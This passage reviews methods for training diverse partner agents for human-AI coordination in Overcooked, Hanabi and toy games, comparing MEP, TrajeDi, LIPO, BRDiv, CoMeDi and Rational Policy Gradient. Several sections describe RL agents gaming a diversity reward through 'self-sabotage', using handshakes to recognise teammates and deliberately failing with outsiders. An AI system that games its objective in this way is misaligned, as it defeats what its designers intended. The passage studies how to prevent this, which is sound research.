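For the second stage, Zhao and colleagues kept three checkpoints from each of the five partners, as in fictitious co-play, and trained a cooperator with them, pairing it with difficult partners more often. They tested the cooperator with a human proxy in 400-step episodes and averaged the scores over five seeds. It scored higher in all five kitchens than cooperators trained with TrajeDi or fictitious co-play, and than one whose partners maximized PD directly. The best results required both the entropy bonus and the extra practice with difficult partners. TrajeDi did best in these kitchens with γ = 1, which turns off its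 discount.

Fictitious co-play had ten self-play runs in this comparison, twice as many as MEP, so the result is good evidence that MEP makes better use of a small population. It doesn't show that MEP beats fictitious co-play with a full-size population, since Strouse and colleagues used 32 runs and saw scores improve as they added runs, up to about that number.

Zhao and colleagues also recruited people online and had each person play with only one agent. On average across the kitchens, MEP scored higher than the other methods and about as high as two people playing together. The self-play scores came from the earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, so that comparison is less direct. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent carried soup in only one direction, while the MEP cooperator went clockwise or counterclockwise depending on where the person stood. It had learned to handle both conventions,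 although the entropy bonus isn't defined in terms of conventions.

The method also has a limited guarantee. If a person's action probabilities at every step are within a fraction ε of those of one partner in the population, the cooperator's score with the person is at least (1 − ε)^T times its score with that partner, where T is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01 and 400 steps, this lower bound is less than 2 percent of the score with the partner, so the guarantee has little practical use. Nearly identical actions lead to similar scores, but very different actions can too.

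### Exchanging the diversity term

*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods in kitchens where the two cooks have different abilities or advantages. The paper's own method, MAZE, trains one population for each role. In every generation it pairs members of the two populations at random and trains them on the task reward plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between action probabilities at each state. It also keeps an archive of past partners and selects new training partners from it.

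To find out how much the choice of diversity term matters, Xue and colleagues replaced theirs with TrajeDi's trajectory term and left the rest of MAZE unchanged. These are the average rewards with a human proxy, at 20 points per soup:

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajeDi | MAZE with trajectory term | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared room, one cook can only handle onions | 101.2 | 90.2 | 81.0 | 112.7 | 118.6 |
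| Asymmetric Advantages | 38.4 | 92.0 | 50.2 | 100.6 | 112.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, larger differences | 55.8 | 79.0 | 48.0 | 98.7 | 111.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 26.9 | 28.6 | 25.4 | 28.0 | 25.0 |

Swapping the term changed the reward by 3 to 13 points, less than the typical variation between runs. Moving the trajectory term from TrajeDi into MAZE added 32 to 51 points in the first three kitchens and almost nothing in the fourth. Xue and colleagues also tested the methods with random partners, self-play partners and partners trained by MAZE. Across all 16 combinations of kitchen and partner, the average rank was 2.75 for TrajeDi, 1.69 for MAZE with the trajectory term and 1.56 for ordinary MAZE.

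This experiment replaced one diversity term with another and did not test removing it, so we can't conclude that diversity terms do nothing. MAZE also differs from TrajeDi in that it trains a separate policy for each role and lets five agents vote on each action. It has a second source of diversity as well, since it groups the partners in its archive by their scores with each of the current agents and picks one from each group. This grouping treats two partners as similar if they score alike with every current agent, even if they take different paths, which may be why the exact form of the action-based term mattered so little.

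The same experiments were also less favorable to MEP than its original evaluation. Among six methods, each trained five times, MEP had an average rank of 3.00, TrajeDi 3.19 and fictitious co-play 3.25. MEP's clearest lead with the human proxy was in the two versions of Asymmetric Advantages.

### The case for counting every difference

A third variant, ADAP, avoids the problem with coin-flippers. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) applies it to cooperative games, adding a penalty equal to the average of exp(−KL(pⱼ, pₖ)) over states and pairs of different partners. Two identical coin-flippers have a divergence of 0 and get the full penalty of 1, while two partners with opposite fixed habits get none. But the penalty is just as low for partners that differ only in the paths they take. In the paper's Overcooked example, two teams divide the work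 in the same way but walk different routes. Members could be swapped between the teams without any loss, yet measures based on actions treat the teams as entirely different.

Still, Sarkar and colleagues, who criticize these terms, acknowledge that they are computationally simple and can be added to ordinary self-play without human data or access to the workings of the game. TrajeDi also doesn't need a designer who knows which parts of a game are interchangeable, as the color-scrambling method of Hu and colleagues does. It isn't always obvious in advance which differences are trivial. The route is a detail in most kitchens, but in Coordination Ring the direction of travel is a convention that partners need to share.

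The task reward also limits how far partners can go to be different. With α = 0.01, the bonus in MEP averages at most about 7 points over a 400-step episode, roughly a third of a soup, so partners that regularly lose a soup through odd behavior end up with less total reward. With α = 0.04, the limit is about 29 points, so losing one soup can increase a partner's total reward.

This balance cannot filter out differences that don't lower the reward. Suppose each of the four meeting points has ten equally short routes. Four partners reach the maximum divergence, ln 4, once no two use the same route, even if all four go East. If training is equally likely to end with any four different routes out of the 40, the partners cover 2.80 meeting points on average, barely more than the 2.73 expected of four independent runs. With only one route to each point, maximizing the divergence term would guarantee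 that the partners cover all four points, so the term's usefulness depends heavily on how many harmless variations a game allows. Sarkar and colleagues propose using the task reward to tell harmless differences from meaningful ones, by checking whether partners from different teams still score well together.

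## Making partners incompatible with one another

Sarkar and colleagues check whether partners from different teams still score well together. The same check can serve as the measure of diversity, so that two policies count as different only if they score badly together. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) introduced LIPO, a method based on this idea. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a closely related method, BRDiv. Both methods require more computation than comparing action probabilities, because the partners have to play with each other during training.

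### What a drop in score proves

Suppose policy a plays first with teammate b and then with teammate b′. The game and a are the same both times, so if the expected return falls, b′ must act differently from b somewhere. The reasoning behind MEP's guarantee also shows how differently. If the action probabilities of b and b′ overlap by at least 1 − δ in every situation, one can match up their random choices so that they agree for all T steps, and earn the same return, with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. With returns between 0 and R, this gives

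|J(a, b) − J(a, b′)| ≤ R · [1 − (1 − δ)^T]

In the ten-round meeting game, R and T are both 10. If the swap lowers the score by 5 points, (1 − δ)^10 can be at most ½, so δ is at least 0.067. If it lowers the score by all 10 points, δ must be 1, which means that in some situation the two teammates never choose the same action. Charakorn and colleagues prove a result of this kind, showing that incompatible policies cannot be similar.

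Like MEP's guarantee, the bound is weak in long games. Over 400 steps, a δ of 0.0017 allows a drop of half the maximum return. So a drop in score rules out near-copies, but it doesn't show that two policies behave very differently overall.

Partners can behave differently without being incompatible, as in the example of the two who reach East by different paths. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial because one best response suits both partners. These differences do not increase a measure of diversity based on compatibility.

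### How LIPO and BRDiv score a population

LIPO trains a population of pairs. Let SP(A) be the self-play return of pair A, and XP(A, B) its cross-play return with pair B, averaged over both ways of mixing the pairs. Each pair A maximizes

SP(A) − λ · max XP(A, B)

where the maximum runs over all other pairs B and the weight λ sets the price of compatibility. Because of the maximum, only the most compatible other pair counts, so a pair cannot make up for being a near-copy of one by being a stranger to the rest.

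LIPO has an optional third term that encourages variety within a convention. Each player draws a random number z, and a classifier predicts z from what the player observes and does. The term rewards the pair when the prediction is good, so different values of z lead to different behavior. The two players draw their numbers independently, so each variant of one player has to work with every variant of the other. Charakorn and colleagues tested the term in a game where two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks, and found that giving it a small weight spread out the agents' paths. Four pairs covered all four landmarks with or without the term. In a similar task used by Teiletche and colleagues, plain self-play runs covered fewer on average.

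BRDiv works on the whole cross-play matrix. It trains K partners p₁, …, p_K and a best response to each, b₁, …, b_K. The entry C(j, k) is the return of partner pⱼ with bₖ, so the diagonal holds the returns of teammates who trained together. The score is

Σⱼ C(j, j) + Σ [C(j, j) − C(j, k)] + Σ [C(j, j) − C(k, j)]

where the second and third sums run over all j and k that differ. Collecting terms gives

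BRDiv = (2K − 1) · (sum of the diagonal) − 2 · (sum of everything else)

Take three partners in the meeting game. In one population they always go East, North and West.

| Ten rounds | Best response to East | Best response to North | Best response to West |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| North | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In another population, two of them go East by different paths.

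| Ten rounds | Best response to East, northern path | Best response to East, southern path | Best response to West |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, northern path | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| East, southern path | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The objectives rate the two populations as follows, with TrajeDi's trajectory divergence for comparison:

| Objective | Three conventions | Two copies of one convention |
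|---|---|---|
| Trajectory divergence, no discount | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| LIPO with λ = 0.25, added over the pairs | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 7.5 + 7.5 + 10 = 25 |
| BRDiv | 5 · 30 − 2 · 0 = 150 | 5 · 30 − 2 · 20 = 110 |

The penalty can also make an inferior convention worth adopting. Suppose a match at North pays only 0.75, for a total of 7.5. A LIPO pair scores 10 − 10λ for copying East and 7.5 for going North, so North is better only if λ is above 0.25. Under BRDiv with three partners, a new convention scores higher than a second copy of East if it is worth more than 2 points. With eight partners, in a game with enough meeting points, the threshold is about 7.3, because the weight on the diagonal grows with K while the penalty for one duplicate stays the same. BRDiv has no λ to tune, but population size partly takes its place.

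### Training partners together or one at a time

LIPO trains all its pairs at once. With eight pairs, it needs returns from 28 cross-play pairings as well as 8 self-play pairings to find each pair's most compatible rival. Each pair also trains against rivals that are themselves changing, so two pairs that both go East may both switch to North at the same time. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, warn that simultaneous training can be unstable for this reason.

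Designers can instead train partners one at a time, freezing each one and training the next to be incompatible with those before it, as in Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi. Training is steadier, and designers can add a partner without retraining the earlier ones. However, each new partner still has to play with all the earlier ones during training, and the frozen partners cannot change their strategies to make room for new ones.

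BRDiv trains its partners together but samples only one self-play pairing and one cross-play pairing at a time. A shared network learns to estimate every entry of the matrix from these samples. This reduces the compute needed for each update, but with eight partners the cross-play episodes are spread across 56 off-diagonal entries.

The number of combinations grows much faster in larger teams, and Rahman and colleagues expect their method to require an impractical amount of computation there. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2025) extend LIPO to more players in *n-LIPO* by making whole teams incompatible. They report that the method finds different winning strategies in StarCraft battles with a single goal.

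### Tests against action-based diversity

Rahman and colleagues compared BRDiv with independent training runs, TrajeDi at five discount settings, and Any-Play, which rewards partners when a classifier can tell them apart by their behavior. They ran each method with five seeds. Each cooperator estimated which training partner a new partner most resembled, then used the best response to that training partner.

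| Game | Partners per population | BRDiv's cooperator with new scripted partners | Correlation between BRDiv score and cooperator's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Reaching (meet at one of four corners) | 4 | Significantly better than all the others | 0.77 |
| Level-Based Foraging (collect three objects together) | 6 | Significantly better than all the others | 0.80 |
| Simple Cooking (chop, blend, plate and serve) | 8 | Worse than the others | Not reported |

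The correlations, which cover the populations of all the methods, suggest that the compatibility score measures something useful. Some seeds of the other methods also produced populations with high BRDiv scores by luck, but BRDiv produced them more consistently. Tuning TrajeDi's discount was less effective than maximizing the BRDiv score directly.

The first two games suit the method very well, though. Cooperative Reaching has four meeting places, and in the other game three objects can be collected in six orders, so each population had as many partners as its game has obvious conventions. Rahman and colleagues also chose games in which different strategies have different best responses.

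In Simple Cooking, BRDiv's partners were so good that its cooperator had less need to learn to work alone. They finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, compared with 30 to 35 for Any-Play's partners and 53 to 233 for TrajeDi's at the three intermediate discounts. The slower partners sometimes stopped working or repeatedly picked up and put down the same item. Cooperators trained with them therefore learned to finish the dish alone, which helped with scripted partners that could do only part of the work.

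This fits the finding of Strouse and colleagues that including partners of varying skill matters a great deal. BRDiv rewards high returns on the diagonal, where each partner is paired with its own best response, so it does not encourage low-skill partners. Adding earlier checkpoints would be an obvious remedy, but this experiment did not include them.

Charakorn and colleagues tested LIPO in two simple games and in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. LIPO found more solutions than the other methods in all four versions of the simple games, including inferior solutions that the others tended to miss. In Overcooked, cooperators trained with its populations were more robust, but the populations still contained some duplication. Of eight partners from one run, two preferred tomato and carrot salad, two preferred chopped lettuce, and another made either chopped lettuce or chopped tomato.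 Partners with the same recipe may still have divided the work differently, since a shared recipe doesn't guarantee a high cross-play return.

### Simulating the cross-play

Loo and colleagues reduced the number of real episodes needed for cross-play by using a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the next observations and rewards from the players' actions. They first train the model together with one self-play agent. Each later partner plays some real episodes with itself and with earlier partners, and the program stores these episodes. The partner then does most of its practice inside the model, which starts from stored situations and simulates 15 steps ahead. The program also uses the stored returns to identify which earlier partner is currently the most compatible, so it needn't retest them all at every update.

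In their Overcooked experiments, Loo and colleagues list 6 million steps per partner for LIPO. If this applies to each of the 36 pairings among eight partners, the total is 216 million. The world-model method takes between 34 million steps in Cramped Room and 108 million in Counter Circuit, which would be half to five sixths fewer. Most of those steps train the model and the first agent, and each further partner takes only 2 to 4 million. Eight plain self-play runs of 6 million steps each would still take fewer steps than the world-model method in four of the five kitchens.

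These savings are in steps of play, not necessarily in computing time. Training the world model takes much longer than training an ordinary first agent, so the time saved depends on how many partners are trained afterward.

The next table gives average soups per episode across the five kitchens. The lower rows show how each method's cooperator did with new partners.

| | LIPO | CoMeDi | World model |
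|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play return of the partners | 8.95 | 9.35 | 12.36 |
| Cross-play return of the partners | 1.32 | 2.80 | 0.42 |
| Cooperator with new LIPO partners | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| Cooperator with new CoMeDi partners | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| Cooperator with new world-model partners | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |

The world model produced the most skilled and least compatible partners, but the cooperator trained with them ranked first of the three cooperators only with new partners made by the same method. It ranked last with LIPO and CoMeDi partners, so greater incompatibility didn't produce a more general cooperator in these kitchens. In a sixth kitchen, where cooks could see only the squares around them, the world-model cooperator ranked first with all three groups of partners. Forty people played with the three cooperators in the standard kitchens and got similar scores with each.

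The technique gave uneven results with other ways of building partners. With fictitious co-play it roughly matched ordinary training (6.18 soups against 5.97), but with MEP the cooperator's score fell from 6.25 to 3.38. Loo and colleagues suspect that errors in the simulated task and entropy rewards build up.

### Useful partners that are compatible

LIPO and BRDiv assume that the conventions a cooperator needs to know are incompatible. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, show that this assumption can fail even in simple games. A partner may need its own best response and still score well with the best response to another partner. The penalty for compatibility then makes training less likely to find that partner. The researchers instead propose finding the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible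 partner.

Suppose the population already has a partner that always goes East and one that always goes West, and the third goes East for five rounds and then West for five. The third partner scores 10 with its own best response and 5 with each of the others, so the population's BRDiv score is 5 · 30 − 2 · 20 = 110. The score would be the same if the third partner were a copy of East, yet the switching partner is the one that would teach a cooperator to keep watching after the first round. LIPO with λ = 0.25 rates the switching partner higher, but only by 26.25 to 25. If the game has no other meeting points, then in every round at least two of the three partners must go to the same place, so 110 is the highest BRDiv score that any three fixed itineraries can reach, and the populations with the duplicate and with the switching partner both reach it.

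Adding an adaptable partner gives a lower BRDiv score than adding a plain copy. A third partner that starts at East and then copies its teammate's last move scores 10 with "always East" and 9 with "always West," and the BRDiv score drops to 92. People often adapt in this way, but a method that penalizes compatibility removes such partners from the population.

The results of Rahman, Fosong and colleagues hint that this matters. In the two games where BRDiv did best overall, its cooperator came first with all but three scripted partners. One of the three went to the corner nearest the cooperator, one walked toward the cooperator, and one went for the object nearest the midpoint between them. All three chose where to go based on the cooperator's position, so a cooperator that has learned to follow may end up waiting for a partner that is following it. The evidence is weak because the gaps were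 not significant and BRDiv did come first with another partner of this type, which considered only the two higher-reward corners.

Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO's partners learn to work against anyone who behaves differently, which would make them poor teammates for people. They expect a cooperator trained with these partners to adapt to others instead, because it can score only by complying with whichever partner it has. That works only if the partner has a convention to comply with, and LIPO's objective does not require low cross-play returns to come from a real convention. A partner can also lower them through self-sabotage, by recognizing an outsider and deliberately failing. Sarkar and colleagues say LIPO does not fundamentally solve this problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) also objects that methods like LIPO create partners without considering what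 the cooperator still needs to learn.

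## Self-sabotage and the attempts to prevent it

Self-sabotage lets a pair of partners earn LIPO's reward for low cross-play returns without finding a new convention. Suppose that players in the ten-round meeting game can also stay home, which scores nothing, and that each pair's total is its self-play return minus half its cross-play return. Two pairs that always go East each have a total of 10 − 5 = 5. Each pair then adds a handshake, an otherwise useless signal by which teammates recognize each other. One pair starts at North and the other at South. If both players give the right signal, they go East for the other nine rounds, and if not, they stay home. Each pair still scores 10 in self-play, but their cross-play return falls to 0, so each pair's total rises to 10, even though teammates still spend nine rounds out of ten at East. A pair that always went West would have a new convention,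 but its total would also be 10.

Refusing outsiders is also easy to learn, because teammates who always give the right signal never reach the situations where they would refuse. Sarkar and colleagues point out that self-play does not determine how a policy behaves in many of these situations, so the policy can include a handshake and a refusal with almost no loss of reward. In their Overcooked example, a cook puts a plate in an odd place. A teammate who knows the signal picks the plate up. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook sabotages the game.

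These partners teach a cooperator very little. If four of them each use a different starting point as a handshake and then all go East, the cooperator can pass only one handshake. It learns that one, earning 10 with that partner and nothing with the other three, an average of 2.5. With four partners that each always go to a different point, it could average 9.25 by following them. After a failed handshake, nothing the cooperator does affects its reward, so it gets no useful practice at responding to a mismatch.

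### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* measured how often sabotage happens. The researchers trained new agents to score well with copies of themselves but badly with a fixed agent. Their baseline, a simplified LIPO, paired the new agent with the fixed agent in a quarter of the games and reversed the reward in those games. The baseline agents averaged almost 24 points with their copies and practically zero with the fixed agent. They often got to zero by playing cards that earlier hints had shown to be unplayable, since three misplayed cards end the game with a score of zero.

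The paper's own method, ADVERSITY, makes it impossible for an agent to know which partner its next action will affect. It builds on off-belief learning, which trains an agent on imagined continuations of a game. Because players can't see their own cards, many different hands are consistent with the same history of moves and hints. At each turn, the program draws one such hand and simulates the agent's action and its partner's reply. It chooses between two ways of doing this:

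- With probability 1 − λ, it draws a hand that would be likely if a less advanced version of the agent had made all the moves so far. A copy of the agent replies, and the rewards count as usual.
- With probability λ, it draws a hand that would be likely if the fixed agent had made those moves. The fixed agent replies, and the rewards count negatively.

The agent learns to predict

±(rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁) + γ² · V(next history)

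where the sign depends on the draw, γ is the discount and V is the estimated value of continuing. The agent sees the same history in both cases, so it has to choose one action for both.

Suppose that playing a useless card lowers the score by c points. The agent's expected immediate reward then changes by −(1 − λ)c + λc = −(1 − 2λ)c, so when λ = 0.25, the agent loses c/2 on average by sabotaging the game. But a hint that a copy understands and the fixed agent misunderstands raises the agent's reward with either partner, which pushes the agent toward a new convention.

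Each agent has seven versions, and each version relies on the beliefs of the one below it. The researchers trained the first four versions together and then the other three, lowering λ in steps from 0.25 in the first version to zero in the fifth. The last three versions therefore had no incentive to score badly with anyone, which may also help explain why sabotage was so rare among the final agents. The table compares the final agents with the baseline, using four fixed agents and three training runs for each.

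| Fixed agent | Score with fixed agent: baseline / ADVERSITY | Knowingly useless plays per game: baseline / ADVERSITY | Score between separate runs: baseline / ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot (prefers rank hints) | 0.00 / 1.94 | 2.36 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 24.09 |
| Color Bot (prefers color hints) | 0.01 / 2.98 | 1.14 / 0.10 | 1.36 / 10.93 |
| Clone Bot (imitates people) | 0.00 / 7.48 | 2.17 / 0.05 | 6.22 / 21.38 |
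| Off-belief learning agent | 0.00 / 9.07 | 2.04 / 0.09 | 3.39 / 8.33 |

Off-belief learning agents make about 0.06 plays per game that count as sabotage even when playing with copies of themselves, so ADVERSITY's rates are close to what ordinary mistakes and risky bets would produce. The baseline agents also sabotaged games with the three fixed agents they had not trained with, an average of 1.57 times per game. The count misses some bad play. For example, the baseline trained against Color Bot often played cards blindly, which counts as sabotage only if hints have ruled the card out.

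Scores with other partners are better evidence that the new conventions are real. One ADVERSITY agent trained against Rank Bot scored about 2 points with it but about 20 with Color Bot, because it had learned to mark playable cards with color hints. The results were less clear for an agent trained against the off-belief learning agent. It scored at most about 4 with any of the seven other agents in the comparison, so few partners may use its conventions.

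ADVERSITY needs a game in which players take turns, see each other's actions and lack some information about the situation. In Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the method has no hidden information to redraw. Sarkar and colleagues add that some situations in Overcooked can arise only in cross-play, so no reinterpretation can make them look like self-play. The method also takes a lot of computation, which the Hanabi researchers call its main limitation. They wanted test partners for other agents and did not try to build a large training population.

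### Making teammates continue from failed handshakes

CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, adds a kind of practice called mixed-play. To train a new policy pₙ alongside an earlier, frozen policy p*, the program does the following in each mixed-play episode:

1. It picks a random time to switch to self-play.
2. Until then, it draws each player's action at every step from either pₙ or p* at random. It doesn't train on these steps.
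3. From the switch onward, pₙ controls both players, and the program rewards it as in ordinary self-play.

If M(pₙ, p*) is the expected return after the switch, the new policy maximizes

J(pₙ, pₙ) − α · J(pₙ, p*) + β · M(pₙ, p*)

where p* is the earlier policy most compatible with pₙ. A policy that gives up after a failed handshake now also loses reward when it is playing with its own copy.

The meeting game shows both the benefit and a weakness. Suppose the earlier pair always goes East. A match there gives a reward of 1, and a match anywhere else gives 0.75. The switch to self-play is equally likely after each of the first nine rounds. The table uses α = 0.5 and β = 1, which Sarkar and colleagues found generally give reasonable policies.

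| New pair's policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Mixed-play | Total without mixed-play | Total with mixed-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always East | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Always West | 7.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| Both start at North, then go East; otherwise stay home | 9.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 9.75 | 11 |
| Go North until both have met there, then go East | 9.75 | 0 | 4.9 | 9.75 | 14.7 |

The pair that stays home after a failed handshake scores higher than the pair with a real new convention without mixed-play, but lower with it. This is because the first pair's players start at North together in only a quarter of mixed-play episodes. In the rest, they stay home after the switch and earn nothing.

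The last pair gets around this by repeating its handshake until it succeeds, which loses only a quarter of a point. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-play works only if repeating the handshake significantly lowers the score. In a game where signals carry no penalty, teammates could identify themselves at every step. The researchers suggest that designers remove unnecessary signals or penalize their use.

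The researchers first tested mixed-play in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, and both must move one or two spaces on each of two turns. They score a point whenever they land on the same space and lose a little for being apart. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The best possible score is 2. After training one pair through self-play, they trained a second pair with different values of β.

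| Weight β | Self-play return | Return with first pair | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

A small mixed-play weight (β) was enough to stop players from stepping off the line, but the second pair still made some poor moves. With β = 1, the second pair copied the first in about a quarter of games. The best setting was β = 0.5. The second pair then played perfectly together and scored 1.38 with a hand-written partner that favored moving left, compared with 0.38 for the first pair. The weight therefore needs tuning, and a designer may not notice a poor setting in a game where sabotage is harder to see.

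### CoMeDi with people

For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues built populations of eight pairs and trained a cooperator from each population. They recruited 25 people online, who played two 40-second rounds with every agent in each of two kitchens. The table gives the average scores.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| The same method without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
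| ADAP (rewards different actions) | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi's lead over the other agents was statistically significant in both kitchens. Its cooperator also did better than an expert human, who averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring. That comparison is weaker because the expert played in person with a separate group of only eight people.

The large gain from mixed-play in Coordination Ring may not come from less sabotage. The cooperator never played with the partners during training. It practiced with copies of itself and learned to imitate recordings of each pair's self-play, where refusals would not normally occur, although it could still have copied handshakes or other wasteful habits. The pairs trained with mixed-play were also better players. Their self-play returns in Coordination Ring ranged from 4.92 to 5.99, compared with 2.75 to 4.56 for pairs trained without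 it, so the cooperator may simply have had better play to imitate.

Most people didn't play in unusual ways, either. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from the Coordination Ring games to the eight conventions. For 20 of the 25 people, the most frequent match was the first convention, which came from plain self-play. Nobody followed one convention throughout, though, so training with the others may still have helped the cooperator. The cooperator had no memory, and one person complained that it sometimes broke a routine the two had established.

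### An outside test of mixed-play

Loo and colleagues tested how well mixed-play prevents sabotage in the four-landmark game that Charakorn and colleagues had used for LIPO. They added a boundary and ended the episode if either agent crossed it, which gave agents an easy way to sabotage the game. They trained eight partners with each method and counted the cross-play episodes that ended early. On average, 59 percent ended early with LIPO and 9 percent with CoMeDi.

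Six of CoMeDi's eight partners never sabotaged, but the last one did so in 57 percent of its cross-play episodes. This may be because the game has only four landmarks, and once earlier partners have taken them all, leaving the arena is an easy way for a new partner to be incompatible. Loo and colleagues also gave mixed-play half the weight of the cross-play penalty, whereas Sarkar and colleagues suggest giving it twice the weight. These results may therefore make CoMeDi look worse than it is.

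Loo and colleagues' method reduced the average to about 1 percent. Mixed-play uses one starting point per episode, but their method can start simulated self-play from any situation that occurred in cross-play. Agents therefore get much more practice at cooperating after things have gone wrong. For this test, the researchers simulated play with the game's exact rules instead of a learned world model.

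However, less sabotage did not clearly lead to better cooperators. In the Overcooked tests from the previous section, LIPO's cooperator delivered more soups than CoMeDi's with all three groups of new partners, and the two did about equally well with people. The researchers did not measure sabotage in Overcooked, so LIPO's training partners may have sabotaged less there than in the landmark game. Sabotage can ruin training in principle, but these results don't show how much harm it does in practice.

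### Sabotage without recognizing anyone

ADVERSITY and mixed-play both try to keep agents from knowing whether their partner is a teammate or an outsider. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that this cannot always prevent sabotage. They use a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number where the two cross. Each player chooses only once and observes nothing beforehand.

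| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two natural conventions are (A, C) and (B, E). Each scores 1 in self-play, and players from different pairs score 0. If the first pair changes C to D, its self-play return falls only to 0.9, but a mixed pair that plays B and D gets −1. The column player plays D with everyone, so it doesn't need to recognize an outsider. D scores less than C whichever row the other player chooses, so the only reason to play it is to lower the cross-play return.

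The argument is correct, but it depends on the size of the penalty. The other mixed pairing, A with E, still scores 0, so the average cross-play return falls to −0.5 rather than −1. With a penalty weight of λ, the first pair scores 1 for playing C and 0.9 + 0.5λ for playing D. Sabotage therefore raises the pair's score only if λ is above 0.2. If a program trains one pair at a time and finds (A, C) first, the second pair also gains nothing by playing D.

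Mixed-play cannot help much, because there are no later moves to practice. At most, it counts the self-play return a second time. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the first pair would then earn 2 for playing C and 2.05 for D, so sabotage still scores slightly higher.

### Requiring every partner to be rational

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. If O is the diversity objective and BR(q) is the set of best responses to a partner q, the problem is to

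maximize O(p₁, …, p_K), where for each pᵢ there is some q with pᵢ ∈ BR(q)

The policy q can be any partner, including one outside the population. This rules out D in the small game, because C earns more with every partner.

In longer games, though, the rule as written allows handshakes. In the earlier example, every match is worth 1, and both players start at North, then go East, and stay home if the handshake fails. Each player earns the maximum of 10 with its own copy, so its policy is a best response to that copy. Its plan to stay home doesn't lower its score, because the handshake never fails in that pairing. The rule would exclude this refusal only if q sometimes missed the handshake and was still worth cooperating with afterward. Neural-network policies do occasionally make random moves, but if failures are rare, training gives the player little reason to handle them well. Mixed-play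 creates such failures on purpose, so it addresses a problem that the rationality rule can leave unsolved.

Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, approximates the rule by giving each partner a separate training teammate, called a manipulator. The partner tries to score well with its manipulator, which in turn learns to behave so that the partner becomes more useful for the diversity objective. This is a form of opponent shaping, where one agent's training takes into account how its behavior changes what another agent learns. Let θᵢ be the parameters of partner i, mᵢ those of its manipulator, and U their expected return together. Each update has four steps:

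1. The program makes a temporary copy of each partner and trains it briefly with its manipulator: θᵢ′ = θᵢ + a · ∇U(θᵢ, mᵢ), where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θᵢ.
2. The temporary copies play with themselves and with one another, which gives an estimate of O.
3. The program changes each manipulator in the direction that would have raised O: mᵢ ← mᵢ + b · ∇O(θ₁′, …, θ_K′), where the gradient is taken with respect to mᵢ.
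4. The actual partner takes one training step with its updated manipulator.

Here a and b are the step sizes. The third step must calculate how a change in the manipulator would alter the partner's learning, and how that change in learning would then alter O. The partner never receives a reward for lowering cross-play. After training, the program discards the manipulators.

Partners also get a small amount of cooperative training with one another. Without it, a manipulator could lower cross-play scores by leaving its partner unprepared to play with anyone else.

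### How the rational partners performed

In Overcooked's Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues compared three ways of training partners:

| Method | Self-play return | Cross-play return |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play penalty alone | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

In cross-play, partners from the first two methods stood in front of the plates so that nobody could finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity. But in the same kitchen, they used Rational Policy Gradient to find a partner that would do badly with a fixed self-play agent. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with this partner, because it had learned to work with cooks who circulate clockwise and the partner went counterclockwise. So the kitchen does have incompatible conventions, at least for agents that can't adapt.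 The perfect cross-play return shows that the two partners could work together, which is also what their extra cooperative training rewarded. A cooperator would probably learn little from the second partner that it could not learn from the first.

The researchers also tested Rational Policy Gradient in STORM, a game that allows more varied conventions. Players collect red and green coins and score when they meet and show the same color. Two partners trained with the method came to prefer different colors. In cross-play, each started with its own color, but they then responded to the mismatch by collecting a matching coin, so they still earned some reward. CoMeDi reduced the cross-play return to zero. When the researchers added a square that took points from both players, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it for sabotage, while those trained with Rational Policy Gradient avoided it.

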